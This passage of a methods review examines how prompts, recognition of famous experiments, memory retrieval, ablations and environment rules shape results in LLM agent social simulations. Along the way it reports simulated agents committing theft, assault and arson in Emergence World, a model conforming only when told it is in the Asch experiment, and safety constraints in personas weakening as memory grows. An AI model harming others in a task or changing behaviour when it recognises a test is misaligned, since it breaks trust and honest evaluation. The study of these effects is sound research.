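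The direction of the effect is also surprising, because the instruction made agents more likely to believe the story. Most agents begin without believing it, so confirmation bias ought to protect them. Telling agents instead to favor information that contradicts their beliefs gave results closer to those with no instruction than to those with the original. The original instruction may have worked as a cue to play a gullible human. In their written reasoning, agents given the original text repeated the line about confirmation bias and endorsed the story. Agents without it often asked for independent verification, or used their knowledge of geography to reject a story about hurricanes at the equator.

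**Social balance.** According to the psychologist Fritz Heider, relations among three people are stable if all three are friends, or if two friends share an enemy. A later version of the theory also allows three mutual enemies. In 2024, Cisneros-Velarde tested whether agents move toward such balance by telling each of three agents how the others felt about one another, then asking whether its new opinion of one of them would be positive or negative.

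In the redesign, the agents had distinct personalities, had to infer the others' relations from group conversation, and described their opinions in their own words. A sentiment-analysis program scored each description as positive or negative. The share of balanced outcomes fell from 60.7% to 34.4%, with 640 runs of each version (a difference of 26.3 points, 95% confidence interval 21.0 to 31.6).

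Agents in the original version frequently cited Heider's theory when explaining their choices, which is direct evidence of recognition. In the redesign, an agent whose two friends were enemies would typically remark on the tension and stay friends with both. But the redesign also removed information, and an agent that hasn't been told that two others are enemies will find it harder to take sides, whether or not the model was trained on Heider's work.

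The researchers also tried the changes separately and attribute a 26-point fall to Unawareness. But according to their methods section, the Unawareness change withholds the facts about who likes whom, so this comparison has the same problem. A cleaner test would keep those facts and disguise the theory, for example by replacing friends and enemies with companies that share or refuse to share suppliers.

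**The telephone game.** In a 2025 study by another group, also led by a researcher named Liu, 15 agents passed a message down a chain. The prompt told each agent to repeat it in its own words "as accurately as possible". The PIMMUR researchers removed the request for accuracy and ran 100 chains of each version. Without the request, the message's semantic similarity to the original fell by an estimated 0.011 more per step. In another 100 chains, the prompt told agents to be as inaccurate as possible. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between these chains and the ones with no instruction about accuracy (P = .079). This is weak evidence that the two are alike, since a real difference can fail to reach significance.

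Deleting the line changes the question here. A researcher can reasonably study how much a message degrades when everyone tries to preserve it, and people who play the game are usually trying to. The instruction is a problem only if the researcher presents the resulting accuracy as a spontaneous trait of the agents. All three versions also kept the phrase "in your own words", which makes agents alter the message.

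In a 2025 study of herding, Cho and colleagues tested whether an agent abandons its answer to a multiple-choice question after learning what others chose. The original prompt listed the other agents' answers. In the redesign, the agent had a short conversation with peers prompted to favor a particular answer and had to infer their views. Over 2,152 questions, agents switched less often in the redesign. The reported odds of switching were 1.54 times as high in the original.

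The conversation is more natural than a list of answers, but it also gives a vaguer signal, which could reduce switching on its own. A list may also be realistic, since participants in Solomon Asch's experiment, the best-known human study of conformity, heard everyone else's answer before giving their own.

In 2023 De Marzo and colleagues had agents join a network one at a time and choose friends from a list showing how many connections each member had. A few agents ended up with very many connections and most with few. The number of agents with *k* connections was roughly proportional to *k*^−α, a power law. In a redesigned version, newcomers could not see the connection counts. They talked to every existing member, wrote a one-sentence impression of each, and used those impressions to choose friends. The connections still roughly followed a power law, with an exponent α of 2.13 compared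 with 1.90 in the original. That difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.37 to 0.84).

This success leaves the cause of the pattern uncertain. The original explanation was that newcomers prefer members who are already popular. Agents in the redesign could not do this directly because they did not know who was popular. Perhaps some personalities appeal to almost everyone, or early members collect more friends because they meet more newcomers. As *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out, researchers cannot tell from a pattern alone which rule produced it, and need to intervene on each candidate rule to find out.

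The redesign also required so many conversations that the researchers reduced the network from the original 2,500 agents to 300. A network of 300 agents requires 44,850 conversations, while 2,500 would have required more than three million. With only 300 agents, a test for a power law can miss sizable departures from one.

### Does recognizing an experiment change the result?

The reproductions that addressed recognition also changed other things. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, isolated recognition better by giving agents the same task with and without the experiment's name. One task was Asch's, in which a participant judges which of several lines matches another in length after hearing a group agree on an obviously wrong answer. In Bose's version, five scripted peers gave the wrong answer before the agent responded.

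When the prompt described a routine group task, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never conformed in 120 trials. When the prompt said that the agent was taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, the model conformed in 83.3% of trials, more than twice the rate of about 37% that Bose gives for humans. When it conformed, the model stated the correct answer and then overrode it. Two Llama models showed conformity at or near zero whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

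With gpt-oss-120B, naming the experiment produced a strong framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether a problem describes gains or losses. Even when the experiment was named, the model showed essentially no sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already spent. This effect was essentially absent in the other conditions too.

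These results support the concern behind Unawareness, but they also show a limit of the audit's test. The unnamed task was the textbook version of one of the most famous experiments in psychology, and a recent model would very probably identify it if asked, yet none of the three models conformed. A recognizable set-up is therefore a reason to investigate a result, but does not by itself invalidate it.

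The name may also have worked as an instruction, since "Asch conformity experiment" contains the word "conformity". To test this, Bose proposes giving agents the wrong name for the experiment. If they show whichever effect the name mentions, regardless of the task, they are following the name. Bose's agents faced scripted peers, so it is still unclear how much recognition matters in a long simulation where agents influence one another.

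### The case for telling the model about the design

Gui and Toubia (2023) argue in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that hiding the design from a model causes problems of its own. They simulated shoppers deciding whether to buy 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal level. As is standard in studies with people, each prompt gave one price and did not mention an experiment. Purchases by about 1,000 human participants fell as the price rose, but simulated purchases with GPT-4o mini rose at first and then fell.

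This seems to happen because the model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. When Gui and Toubia prompted it to supply the missing details, raising the product's price also raised the prices it generated for competing products and for the shopper's previous purchase. Randomization in a real experiment keeps such background facts unrelated to the price, but in the simulation they changed with it.

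The researcher wants *P*(*Y* | do(*D*)), the probability of a purchase (*Y*) when someone sets the price to *D*. The model may instead supply *P*(*Y* | *D*), the probability of a purchase when the price happens to be *D*. A prompt that hides the experimental design can be read as either question, and even a better model cannot give one answer that is right for both.

Their solution is to tell the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range. This reduced the error in predicted purchase rates by between 1% and more than 60%, depending on the model. However, some of the improvement may come from a change of role, because the prompt without this information called the model "a customer", while the prompt with it called the model "an expert in predicting customer behavior". *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) raises the same general problem, arguing that researchers can keep people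 blind to a treatment but that a model rebuilds the whole scenario around it.

Separating the design from the expected result resolves much of the conflict. Gui and Toubia told the model how the price was assigned, but not that demand should fall as prices rise. The Unawareness principle forbids disclosing either, which seems too strict for a model that forecasts human choices. For agents acting in a shared world, it makes more sense to hide the hypothesis and have the environment supply the facts that the model would otherwise invent. Supplying facts can also make behavior less realistic. When Gui and Toubia specified the price of a competing product, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, a much sharper rule than real shoppers follow.

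### When the instruction is the treatment

An experiment can be sound even when researchers prompt its agents to be biased. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, found that their agents tended to converge on scientifically accurate views, which made them poor models of people who resist a consensus on issues such as climate change. When the researchers then prompted the agents to show confirmation bias, opinions fragmented.

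The instruction resembles the one in the fake-news study, but Chuang and colleagues presented it as the treatment and reported what happened without it. Their result supports the claim that agents split into camps if they have this bias, but it does not show that language models have the bias without the instruction. The group-level effect is still worth knowing because it is hard to predict from the text of the instruction. Similar instructions led to the spread of a false belief in one simulated population and to divided opinion in another.

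The same distinction applies to personas. A study of how agreeable people respond to favors needs agreeable agents, but a strong persona can determine their response regardless of the favor. In one of Bose's experiments, a peer either did the agent a favor or did not, and then asked for something costly. Agents with a one-sentence agreeable persona always complied, and those with a disagreeable persona almost never did, with or without the favor. The experiment could not have shown an effect of the favor in either group. Researchers can catch this in a small pilot by checking whether the outcome varies at all among agents with the same persona.

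Researchers can also mistake a seeded goal for goal injection. Without Isabella's intention to hold a party, Smallville would still have run but there would probably have been no party, so her intention is a violation under the audit's rule. But Park and colleagues were making a claim about what followed from her intention, not the intention itself. Researchers therefore need to state exactly which result they are claiming before they delete anything.

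### Delete, reverse and ask

The fake-news reproduction suggests a way to test any suspect line in a prompt. Researchers run the simulation with the original prompt, with the line deleted, and with the line reversed. They run each version several times and keep everything else fixed. Comparing all three versions is more informative than only deleting or only reversing the line.

| After deletion | After reversal | Likely explanation |
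| --- | --- | --- |
| The result remains | The result remains | The line has little influence |
| The result remains | The opposite result appears | Agents obey the line, but they also show the behavior without it |
| The result disappears | The opposite result appears | The line produces the result and belongs in the paper as a treatment |
| The result weakens | Much the same as after deletion | The line matters, possibly for a reason other than its literal meaning |

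The fake-news study fits the last row, but its reversed line changed more than the direction of the bias. The original named confirmation bias and said that humans often exhibit it, while the reversed version left both out. A better reversal would change only the direction. Because even harmless rewording can shift results, researchers should also repeat the comparison with at least one paraphrase of the rest of the prompt, as the PIMMUR researchers did.

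The last step is to show the instructions to a model in a new conversation that contains nothing else about the study. The researcher should use the same model that plays the agents, since models differ in what they recognize, and include a prompt from the middle of a run, when the accumulated history may give more away. The first question should be open, such as "What is happening here?", and should not mention experiments. The researcher should then ask what the study is testing and what result its authors expect. An answer such as "two people are bargaining over a price" only describes the task, but the researcher should investigate further if the model correctly predicts the finding.

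Researchers can next compare a version that names the experiment, one that doesn't, and one with the same structure but an unfamiliar story. For example, Bose replaced the lines in Asch's task with strings of invented symbols. If all three versions give the same result, recognition of the experiment probably isn't causing it. If the result appears only in the familiar version, the model may be reproducing what it has read. The disguised task has to be as easy as the original, though. The Llama models made errors on up to 10% of the symbol tasks even without peers, and such errors can be mistaken for a social effect or hide one.

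Disguising an experiment will not always work if the model's training data covers the literature well. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, which should have no information about experiments devised after its training data ends. The researchers did not test this in their reproductions, and such a model would also lack much of the information needed to simulate present-day life.

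Readers can do part of this check if the paper includes its full prompts. They can look for sentences that describe the finding rather than the situation, and they can ask a fresh model the question in a few minutes. Deleting and reversing lines in the prompts requires the code and enough money to run the simulation again, so authors are much better placed than readers to do this, before they publish.

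## Setting memory and retrieval, and removing parts to test them

Researchers write an agent's persona and instructions, but much of the agent's prompt during a run comes from stored records of its past. Researchers also choose the rules for storing and retrieving these records, so two agents with the same model and persona can receive quite different prompts in the same situation.

### The memory system in Smallville

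Park and colleagues designed Smallville's memory system in 2023 to keep a full record of each agent's experiences and show the model a small part of it at a time. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not take in the whole record, and condensing it into one summary made the agents' answers vague.

The record, called the memory stream, is a list in plain English of everything the agent has observed, with entries as ordinary as "The refrigerator is empty". When the program needs memories for a prompt, it scores every entry on three components.

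- **Recency** starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the entry.
- **Importance** is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the program stores the entry. Cleaning up a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
- **Relevance** is similarity in meaning to the current situation. The model turns both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and the program calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction (their cosine similarity).

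The program rescales each component so that the lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then adds them up:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ determine how much each component counts, and Park and colleagues set all three to 1. The program puts as many of the highest-scoring entries into the prompt as will fit.

An invented example shows what the weights do. An agent sees a neighbor looking up at her gutter, and the prompt has room for one more memory. The table gives the rescaled scores of three entries from a longer stream. The highest total under each set of weights is in bold.

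| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Equal weights | Relevance doubled | Recency doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: She waved this morning | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | **2.5** |
| B: She is getting divorced | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | **1.8** | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| C: She asked to borrow a ladder | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | **2.5** | 2.3 |

With equal weights, the agent remembers the divorce and might offer sympathy. If relevance is doubled, it remembers the ladder instead, and if recency is doubled, it remembers only that she waved. The difference can then affect the rest of the run.

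The decay factor probably matters less than it seems to, because recency is rescaled. Suppose the program has just retrieved one entry and has left the oldest untouched for 48 hours. An entry last retrieved 24 hours ago then gets a rescaled recency of 0.47. A factor of 0.99, which doubles the speed of forgetting, lowers this only to 0.44, while a factor of 0.9 would lower it to 0.07. Retrieving an entry also resets its recency, so an entry used in one prompt becomes more likely to be used in the next.

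Importance ratings depend on another prompt, which gives brushing one's teeth as an example of a 1 and a breakup or a college acceptance as examples of a 10. Different examples might have produced different ratings. Park and colleagues note that retrieval can be implemented in many ways, and they left tuning these functions to future work.

Two other components add entries to the stream. Reflections are conclusions that the model draws from an agent's experiences. The program asks for them when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. It shows the model the agent's 100 latest memories and asks which three questions they could answer. It then retrieves memories for each question and asks the model for insights and the entries that support them. Later reflections can build on earlier ones. When asked whom he would like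 to spend an hour with, the student Klaus chose the neighbor he ran into most often if he had only observations, but chose Maria, who shares his interest in research, if he also had reflections.

Plans keep an agent's day coherent. The model drafts the day in five to eight parts, then divides them into hours and into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. A model asked only what an agent named Klaus would do at a given moment has him eat lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1 p.m.

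Observations, reflections and plans share the same limited space in the prompt, and retrieval sometimes returns an odd combination. One agent, Tom, remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election at Isabella's party but not that he had heard there would be one. Agents also changed where they went as their memories grew. Many had lunch at the cafe at first, but some began eating at a nearby bar as they learned about it. Park and colleagues classed this as an error and joked about an "afternoon drinking habit", but another team could have reported it as an emergent custom.

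### What the original ablation measured

Park and colleagues tested the components by ablation, removing or disabling part of a system to see what it contributes. At the end of the two-day run, they interviewed the agents, asking five questions on each of five topics: self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. One question was what the agent would do if its breakfast were burning. They interviewed the full system and three versions without access to some or all of the memory stream. For a human baseline, a crowdworker watched a replay of each agent's life and answered in that agent's voice.

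The judges were 100 people recruited online. Each watched a replay of one agent, read the five sets of answers to one question per topic, and ranked them from most to least believable. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system made for ranking video game players. A higher rating means more expected wins.

| Source of the answers | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 29.89 |
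| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworker | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

All differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory. The paper describes the gap between the full system and the version with no memory as eight standard deviations. The standard deviation here measures uncertainty about the ratings, which shrinks as more people take part, rather than how much the answers varied, so the gap is smaller than it sounds. Under TrueSkill's default settings, these ratings imply that the full system would win about 93% of comparisons with the version that has no memory, and about 69% of comparisons with the version that lacks only reflections.

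The ablation is good evidence that the components make interview answers more believable. Park and colleagues never ran a town without the components, so the ablation did not test whether the town's group behavior depended on them. All the versions answered from memories that the full system had built. An agent "without reflections" could not read its reflections during the interview, but they had already influenced where it went and whom it talked to for two days.

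Park and colleagues deliberately chose not to rerun the simulation for each version, because the histories would have differed and the judges would have been comparing answers about different lives. They add that their method probably understates the components' importance. Those are fair reasons when the outcome is the quality of an answer, but a researcher making a claim about the group needs to measure how the histories differ. News might spread just as well in a town without reflections, since passing it on takes only a memory and a conversation. Arriving somewhere at an agreed time seems more likely to depend on plans. Confirming either guess would require new runs.

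### Changing the form or length of memory

Later experiments varied memory and measured what happened to the group. Their results depend heavily on what the researchers changed.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, Ye and colleagues showed agents the same past rounds in four formats, using either a table or sentences, with or without summary statistics such as each player's cooperation rate. On GPT-5.2, cooperation rates differed by up to 6.2 percentage points between formats. The largest differences on Claude Haiku 4.5 (2.7 points) and DeepSeek V3.2 (1.0 point) could be due to chance.

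The largest gap on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 13.8 points, more than twice the gap on GPT-5.2, but it could also be due to chance. Both models had 30 runs per display, so Gemini's runs varied much more. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the display matters a good deal for Gemini or not at all.

Ye and colleagues also varied how many rounds agents could remember in a simulated social network. For 15 rounds, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation could post, repost, reply or stay silent. One outcome measure was stance assortativity, which is 0 if agents interact with agents who share their opinion as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they interact only with them. In their first paper, Ye and colleagues found that extending the memory window from two rounds to four had no significant effect with GPT-5.2, but added that this was "not proof of robustness".

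In the follow-up, GPT-5.2 again showed no detectable change, but the longer memory window raised assortativity by 0.063 on Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.080 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.092 on DeepSeek V4 Flash. This made the network look more like an echo chamber on all three models. For comparison, raising the probability that an agent acts in a given round from 0.3 to 0.5 increased their assortativity by 0.10 to 0.11.

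The display experiment changed only how the history was presented, and a fixed cutoff determined what agents in the network remembered. Neither experiment varied a retrieval rule like Smallville's, so a small effect in either is no reason to assume that retrieval weights are harmless.

### Swapping whole memories

Replacing the content of an agent's memory is a much bigger change. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) did this in a world of 50 agents, as part of a larger project that ran the same world ten times. The agents had different personas and no assigned task, and they could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats. Unlike Smallville's agents, they wrote their own memories and chose what to record.

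In a separate world, the researchers added one more agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They copied saved agents outside the running world, swapped either their personas or their memories, and gave the copies 40 tasks that produced 105 measures of behavior. They then calculated how far each copy was from the average ordinary agent, on a scale where 0 is that average and 1 is the farthest the authoritarian agent ever got from it.

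| | Ordinary memory | Authoritarian agent's memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary persona | 0.187 | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian persona | 0.567 | 0.898 |

The figures for swapped agents are averages over 20 ordinary agents, each paired with the same authoritarian one. Giving an ordinary agent the authoritarian agent's memory moved it 59% of the way from 0.187 to 0.898, and giving it the persona instead moved it 53%. Alisch and colleagues round both to about 60%. Memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs, but the average difference was small (0.037 on the scale, 90% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.063).

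The comparison does not fully separate experience from personality. An agent with an authoritarian persona writes authoritarian notes, so an agent that receives those notes also receives some of that persona. Alisch and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the 20 pairs share one extreme donor, one world and one model. With another donor, the persona might matter much more than the memory, or much less.

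They also swapped the memories and conversation histories of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, in a running world, but left their personas unchanged. Over the next 24 hours, the agent with Jacquelynn's persona and Leonard's past sent 1,148 messages to particular agents, compared with 53 when the researchers continued the world without a swap. Of the 1,148 messages, 37% went to Leonard's regular partners. One of those partners, Mary, had not been altered. Without the swap, she sent Leonard 574 messages. After it, she sent none to the agent with his persona and began writing to the one with his past.

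This is a change in relationships as well as in one agent's test answers, but it involves only two agents. The exchange also included their conversation histories, and a language model tends to continue in the style of the text it is given, so it is unclear how much the written memories contributed on their own. Exchanging the pair's personas instead changed how active the agents were about as much as exchanging their pasts did, but it barely affected whether they preferred private messages or public posts.

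These findings are compatible with the small effects of display, because a table and a paragraph can give an agent the same past events, while a swap changes those events.

### Copies that remember different things

A language model's weights do not change during simulations like these, so any lasting difference between two copies with the same persona must come from what they read, including their memories, recent conversations and surroundings. Random word choices can start a difference, but it lasts only if it is recorded. The swaps show that such records can matter about as much as the persona, so copies that start with the same prompt may later behave differently.

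The swaps show how much memory can affect an agent when its content is extreme, as the authoritarian agent's was, but not how far ordinary copies drift apart. Everyday experience may have much less effect. The ordinary agents in Alisch and colleagues' study had different personas and histories, yet they averaged only 0.187 from their common center. In the study by Zheng, Luo and Luu, identical agents' questionnaire answers shifted nearly as much after writing alone as after talking to one another. This suggests that an agent's own accumulated text can change its later answers even if no other agent contributes to it.

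In a direct test, researchers would start several copies of an agent with the same persona, let them build up separate histories, and then exchange or erase their memories. If the differences between the copies move with the exchanged memories, or disappear when the memories are erased, the copies differed only in their memories. Researchers could also give all the copies one shared memory. This would remove one source of divergence, but a mistake or planted falsehood in that memory could influence every copy.

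A paper reporting that copies stayed alike or diverged should therefore state whether the copies had separate memories, who or what wrote those memories, and whether the program ever cleared them. These details also matter outside simulations. Alisch and colleagues warn that a safety constraint written into a persona may hold when a company deploys an agent but become unreliable as the agent's memory grows.

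### What a good ablation requires

To find out whether a group pattern depends on a component, researchers have to run the simulation without that component from the start. They should then measure a property of the group, such as the share of agents who have heard a piece of news. They also need several runs with the component and several without it, because with only one of each they can't tell the component's effect from the ordinary differences between runs.

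Removing components one at a time can be misleading, because the effect of one may depend on the others. In the table of swapped agents, adding the authoritarian memory to an ordinary persona raised the distance by 0.417, but removing it from the authoritarian agent lowered the distance by only 0.331. A researcher who added the memory would therefore report a larger effect than one who removed it. In a more extreme case, either of two components might be enough to sustain a pattern. Removing each one separately would then change nothing, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

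Researchers can use a factorial design to test the components in combination. Each of Smallville's three components can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. Park and colleagues tested four of them, removing reflections first, then plans, then observations. The 1.24-point drop they found when they removed plans (from 26.88 to 25.64) therefore applies only to agents that already lack reflections, and nobody knows how an agent with reflections but no plans would have scored.

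A full design is expensive because running each of the eight combinations ten times takes 80 runs, and a single run of Smallville cost thousands of dollars. Researchers can reduce the cost by using a smaller town and testing only the two components that their explanation relies on, which takes four combinations. If they still cannot afford repeated runs, they can describe a component as part of their system without claiming that it caused the group's behavior.

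Deleting a component can also change more than the researcher intends. In Smallville, removing reflections would leave room in the prompt for more observations, so the test would change both. A fairer comparison would replace the reflections with neutral text of the same length. Some deletions also stop agents from functioning normally. If agents without plans keep going back to lunch, a meeting may fail for reasons unrelated to coordination, so researchers should check that agents can still handle an ordinary day before interpreting the group result.

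Readers can check most of this in the methods section. The key detail is whether the researchers ran a new simulation for each version of the agents or only asked new questions of agents from an existing simulation. An ablation table can look equally rigorous in both cases.

### Measuring a proposed mechanism

Ablation tests whether a pattern needs an existing component. Researchers can also add a proposed cause and measure its effect. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* develops this approach into a method called RePair. It requires researchers to make a prediction first and then compare matched worlds with and without the supposed cause, whereas many earlier studies explained a pattern after it appeared.

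The paper's main example is residential segregation. The simulated agents are households that can stay or move away over 20 periods. The outcome, *Y*, is the rate at which white households leave minus the rate at which Black households leave, in percentage points per period.

The researchers first build a baseline world without any proposed cause. They check that it runs correctly, that some households are willing and able to move, and that *Y* has room to rise or fall. If nobody moved, no rule about neighbors could show an effect. They use only baseline runs to choose settings, such as the list of available actions, and then hold those settings fixed. They can't pick settings that make a favored explanation look good, because they have not yet run any.

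Next, they write each proposed cause as one sentence to add to every agent's profile, and register whether it should raise or lower *Y*. They also prepare several wordings with the same meaning. A configuration is one combination of a model, a wording of the rule, a wording of the profile and a wording of the world. In each configuration, they compare the world with the rule to a matched world without it:

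effect = σ × (*Y* with the rule − *Y* without the rule)

Here σ is +1 if the researchers predicted an increase and −1 if they predicted a decrease, so a positive signed effect always supports the prediction. They average this signed effect over many configurations and calculate how uncertain the average is.

For segregation, they tested four rules that should widen the gap in departures and four that should narrow it. An aversion to being in the minority widened it most consistently, and a preference for integrated neighborhoods narrowed it most clearly. They also built worlds for contributions to a common fund, group polarization and the spread of cooperation. Across all four worlds, the estimated effects of 12 of the 23 rules had 90% confidence intervals entirely on the predicted side of zero. If none of the rules had an effect, about one would be expected to pass this test by chance. The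 other 11 may still have effects that the study could not detect.

Averaging over configurations also showed which conclusions depend on the implementation. In the common-fund world, some wordings of a rule about disliking inequality raised the outcome while others lowered it. Moving the same sentence elsewhere in the profile could also change its effect. Eight configurations were enough to identify the strongest of the five rules reliably. Even with 40 configurations, random subsets of the data led to the right conclusion about all five rules only 80% of the time.

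The last step is to read the logs, because a measured effect does not prove that the proposed explanation is correct. In the world about the spread of cooperation, adding a rule could change contributions in the first period, before agents had seen what their partners did. Contagion between agents cannot explain that change. In the polarization world, some rules increased discussion, the first part of the proposed explanation, without making the group's opinions more extreme.

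A measured effect shows what happens when agents have the rule in their prompts, and they might behave differently without it. The same limit applies to Chuang and colleagues' instruction to show confirmation bias.

Researchers could apply the same steps to memory. Suppose a team believes that news spreads through a simulated town because the program favors important memories. The team could set the importance weight to zero in half of a set of matched runs, leave everything else unchanged, and compare how many agents know the news after two days. They could then check the retrieval logs to see whether the news entered fewer prompts and whether this happened before its spread slowed. If the news entered as many prompts as in the unchanged runs, the team would need another explanation, even if fewer agents had heard it.

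## Setting the rules of the simulated world

Researchers write the environment rules, which determine what can happen to agents and therefore what they can remember. These rules set the available actions, the resources agents need, the penalties, what agents can see and when they act. Agents may set fire to buildings if the program has a function for it, but without a function for lending money, they can only talk about loans.

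### The rules of Emergence World

Emergence AI, the company that built Emergence World, started five towns with the same ten residents, tools and laws. Four towns ran on one model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. Each run could last up to 15 days.

An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies when its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Every agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who award grants by vote. It can also ask for credits as a gift or steal them.

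Agents' other needs include one called Influence. The prompt lists several ways to restore it, such as getting a law passed, writing a good blog post, or asserting "social dominance through physical interactions". The examples include punching, intimidating, kissing and hugging, followed by a warning that physical violence is criminal.

Akkil and colleagues list theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding as prohibited, but their published texts treat the five inconsistently. The prompt and the tool descriptions both state that punching and stealing are illegal. Arson appears only in its tool description, as an extreme criminal act to use "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads more like role-playing advice than a ban. The published prompt does not forbid deception or hoarding, and the town's starting constitution mentions none of the five.

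The code does not enforce the bans. It stops agents from voting outside the town hall, but it carries out a punch, a theft or an arson attack whenever the agent is close enough to the target. It leaves punishment to the residents, who can file complaints at the police station or pass laws with 70% approval. A law can remove a resident, and one agent, Mira, voted for its own removal.

Akkil and colleagues included the crime tools to create "genuine moral dilemmas". This is reasonable, because researchers can only observe restraint in agents that are able to commit crimes.

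### What happened in the five towns

The crime totals below come from the company's post about the study, in which Akkil and colleagues describe one run per town that they consider representative.

| Town | Crimes | Survivors out of 10 | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favor |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Moderate number, 55–85% in favor |
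| Mixed | 352 | 3 | Many votes, close to 55% in favor |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about 4 days | Few proposals, high approval |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within 7 days | None |

Only completed punches, thefts and arson attacks count as crimes, which excludes failed attempts and intimidation. The published counts do not all fit this definition, and some disagree with each other. For the mixed town, the post gives 352 crimes, but a breakdown by agent in the paper by Akkil and colleagues adds up to 237. That breakdown includes an act of intimidation by an agent called Kade, which the definition excludes. It also lists 28 arson attacks by another agent, Flora, while the paper elsewhere gives her total as 56. The company has released the logs, so other researchers could recount the crimes.

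The totals also depend on how long each town lasted. The Gemini town had over three times as many crimes as the Grok town, but both averaged about 46 a day. If the Grok town had lasted 15 days at that pace, it would have had about 690 crimes, almost the same number as the Gemini town.

The voting rules may have affected the approval rates in a similar way. With ten residents, a law needs seven supporters. The proposer counts as one, so the law passes automatically after six more votes in favor. The Claude town's 332 votes on 58 proposals average 5.7 per proposal, close to the six needed. If voting closes once a law has passed, up to three residents may have had no chance to vote on a typical proposal, and the 98% approval rate would leave out their opinions. Akkil and colleagues interpret approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, but the rule for ending a vote may account for some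 of the high approval.

The constitution also requires every agent to take part in votes, so the Claude agents' lawmaking was not entirely spontaneous. But the instruction alone was not enough to make agents vote, since the GPT-5-mini agents had it too and never did.

### What the comparison supports

The towns had the same roles, tools, rules and starting resources, but their outcomes were very different. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the overall pattern was consistent, though the numbers varied. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters in this simulated world.

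"Model" here means a particular configuration. Each model ran at its vendor's default temperature, and the company used a version of Grok that does not reason before answering. The prompt includes the name of the model that powers the agent, so it differed slightly between towns. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models rather than each vendor's best, and they warn against using the results as a ranking.

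The comparison can't show that a model has a general tendency toward crime or peace. Write *Y*(*m*, *e*) for the number of crimes with model *m* under environment rules *e*. The study measured *Y* for several models under a single set of rules, *e*₁. The difference

*Y*(Gemini, *e*₁) − *Y*(Claude, *e*₁)

is large, but under other rules it could shrink, disappear or change sign. A claim about a general trait would require the difference to persist across many sets of rules.

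The study also cannot separate the model's effect from that of the rules, because the rules never varied. Yet Akkil and colleagues write, in defining their crime measure, that a high count under identical rules makes coercive behavior "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". This does not follow, since Gemini agents may punch often only because punching restores Influence, while Claude agents ignore the same incentive. The crimes would then depend on both the model and the rule, and removing either would prevent them.

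In the company's more carefully worded post, Akkil and colleagues describe the results as examples of what the platform can measure and write, "We do not present these as causal claims about the underlying models." The paper includes a similar caveat.

The mixed town also makes it possible to compare how the same model behaved among different neighbors. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the more peaceful majority restrained them. But Grok ran only three residents of the mixed town, and most residents of the all-Grok town had other roles. In the mixed town, Gemini ran the conflict mediator, Anchor, whose role description recommends "physical confrontations", and the resource strategist, Flora, whose description suggests destabilizing rivals. Both characters were fighting within hours in the all-Grok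 town. A fairer comparison would use only the three roles that Grok played in both towns.

Roles do not fully explain the crime rates either. The mixed town included three copies of Gemini, and crimes made up 7.8% of Flora's actions, 3.1% of Mira's and 0.6% of Anchor's. Anchor had the lowest rate even though its instructions were the most openly confrontational of the three. Copies of one model can therefore behave very differently under the same rules, although these copies also had different roles and histories.

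### Arson, enforcement and energy

Akkil and colleagues report no run in which they changed a rule. The company's post lists the effect of rules and constraints among the questions the platform could help answer. Removing the arson tool, enforcing the bans or making energy plentiful would be especially informative.

Removing the arson tool would have eliminated arson in every town, including 55 of the 237 crimes in the mixed town's breakdown. It might also have prevented some of the other crimes. Kade, which ran on Claude, committed its only three offenses after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice. It intimidated Flora once and stole from Flora twice. But agents might have punched their rivals more often instead.

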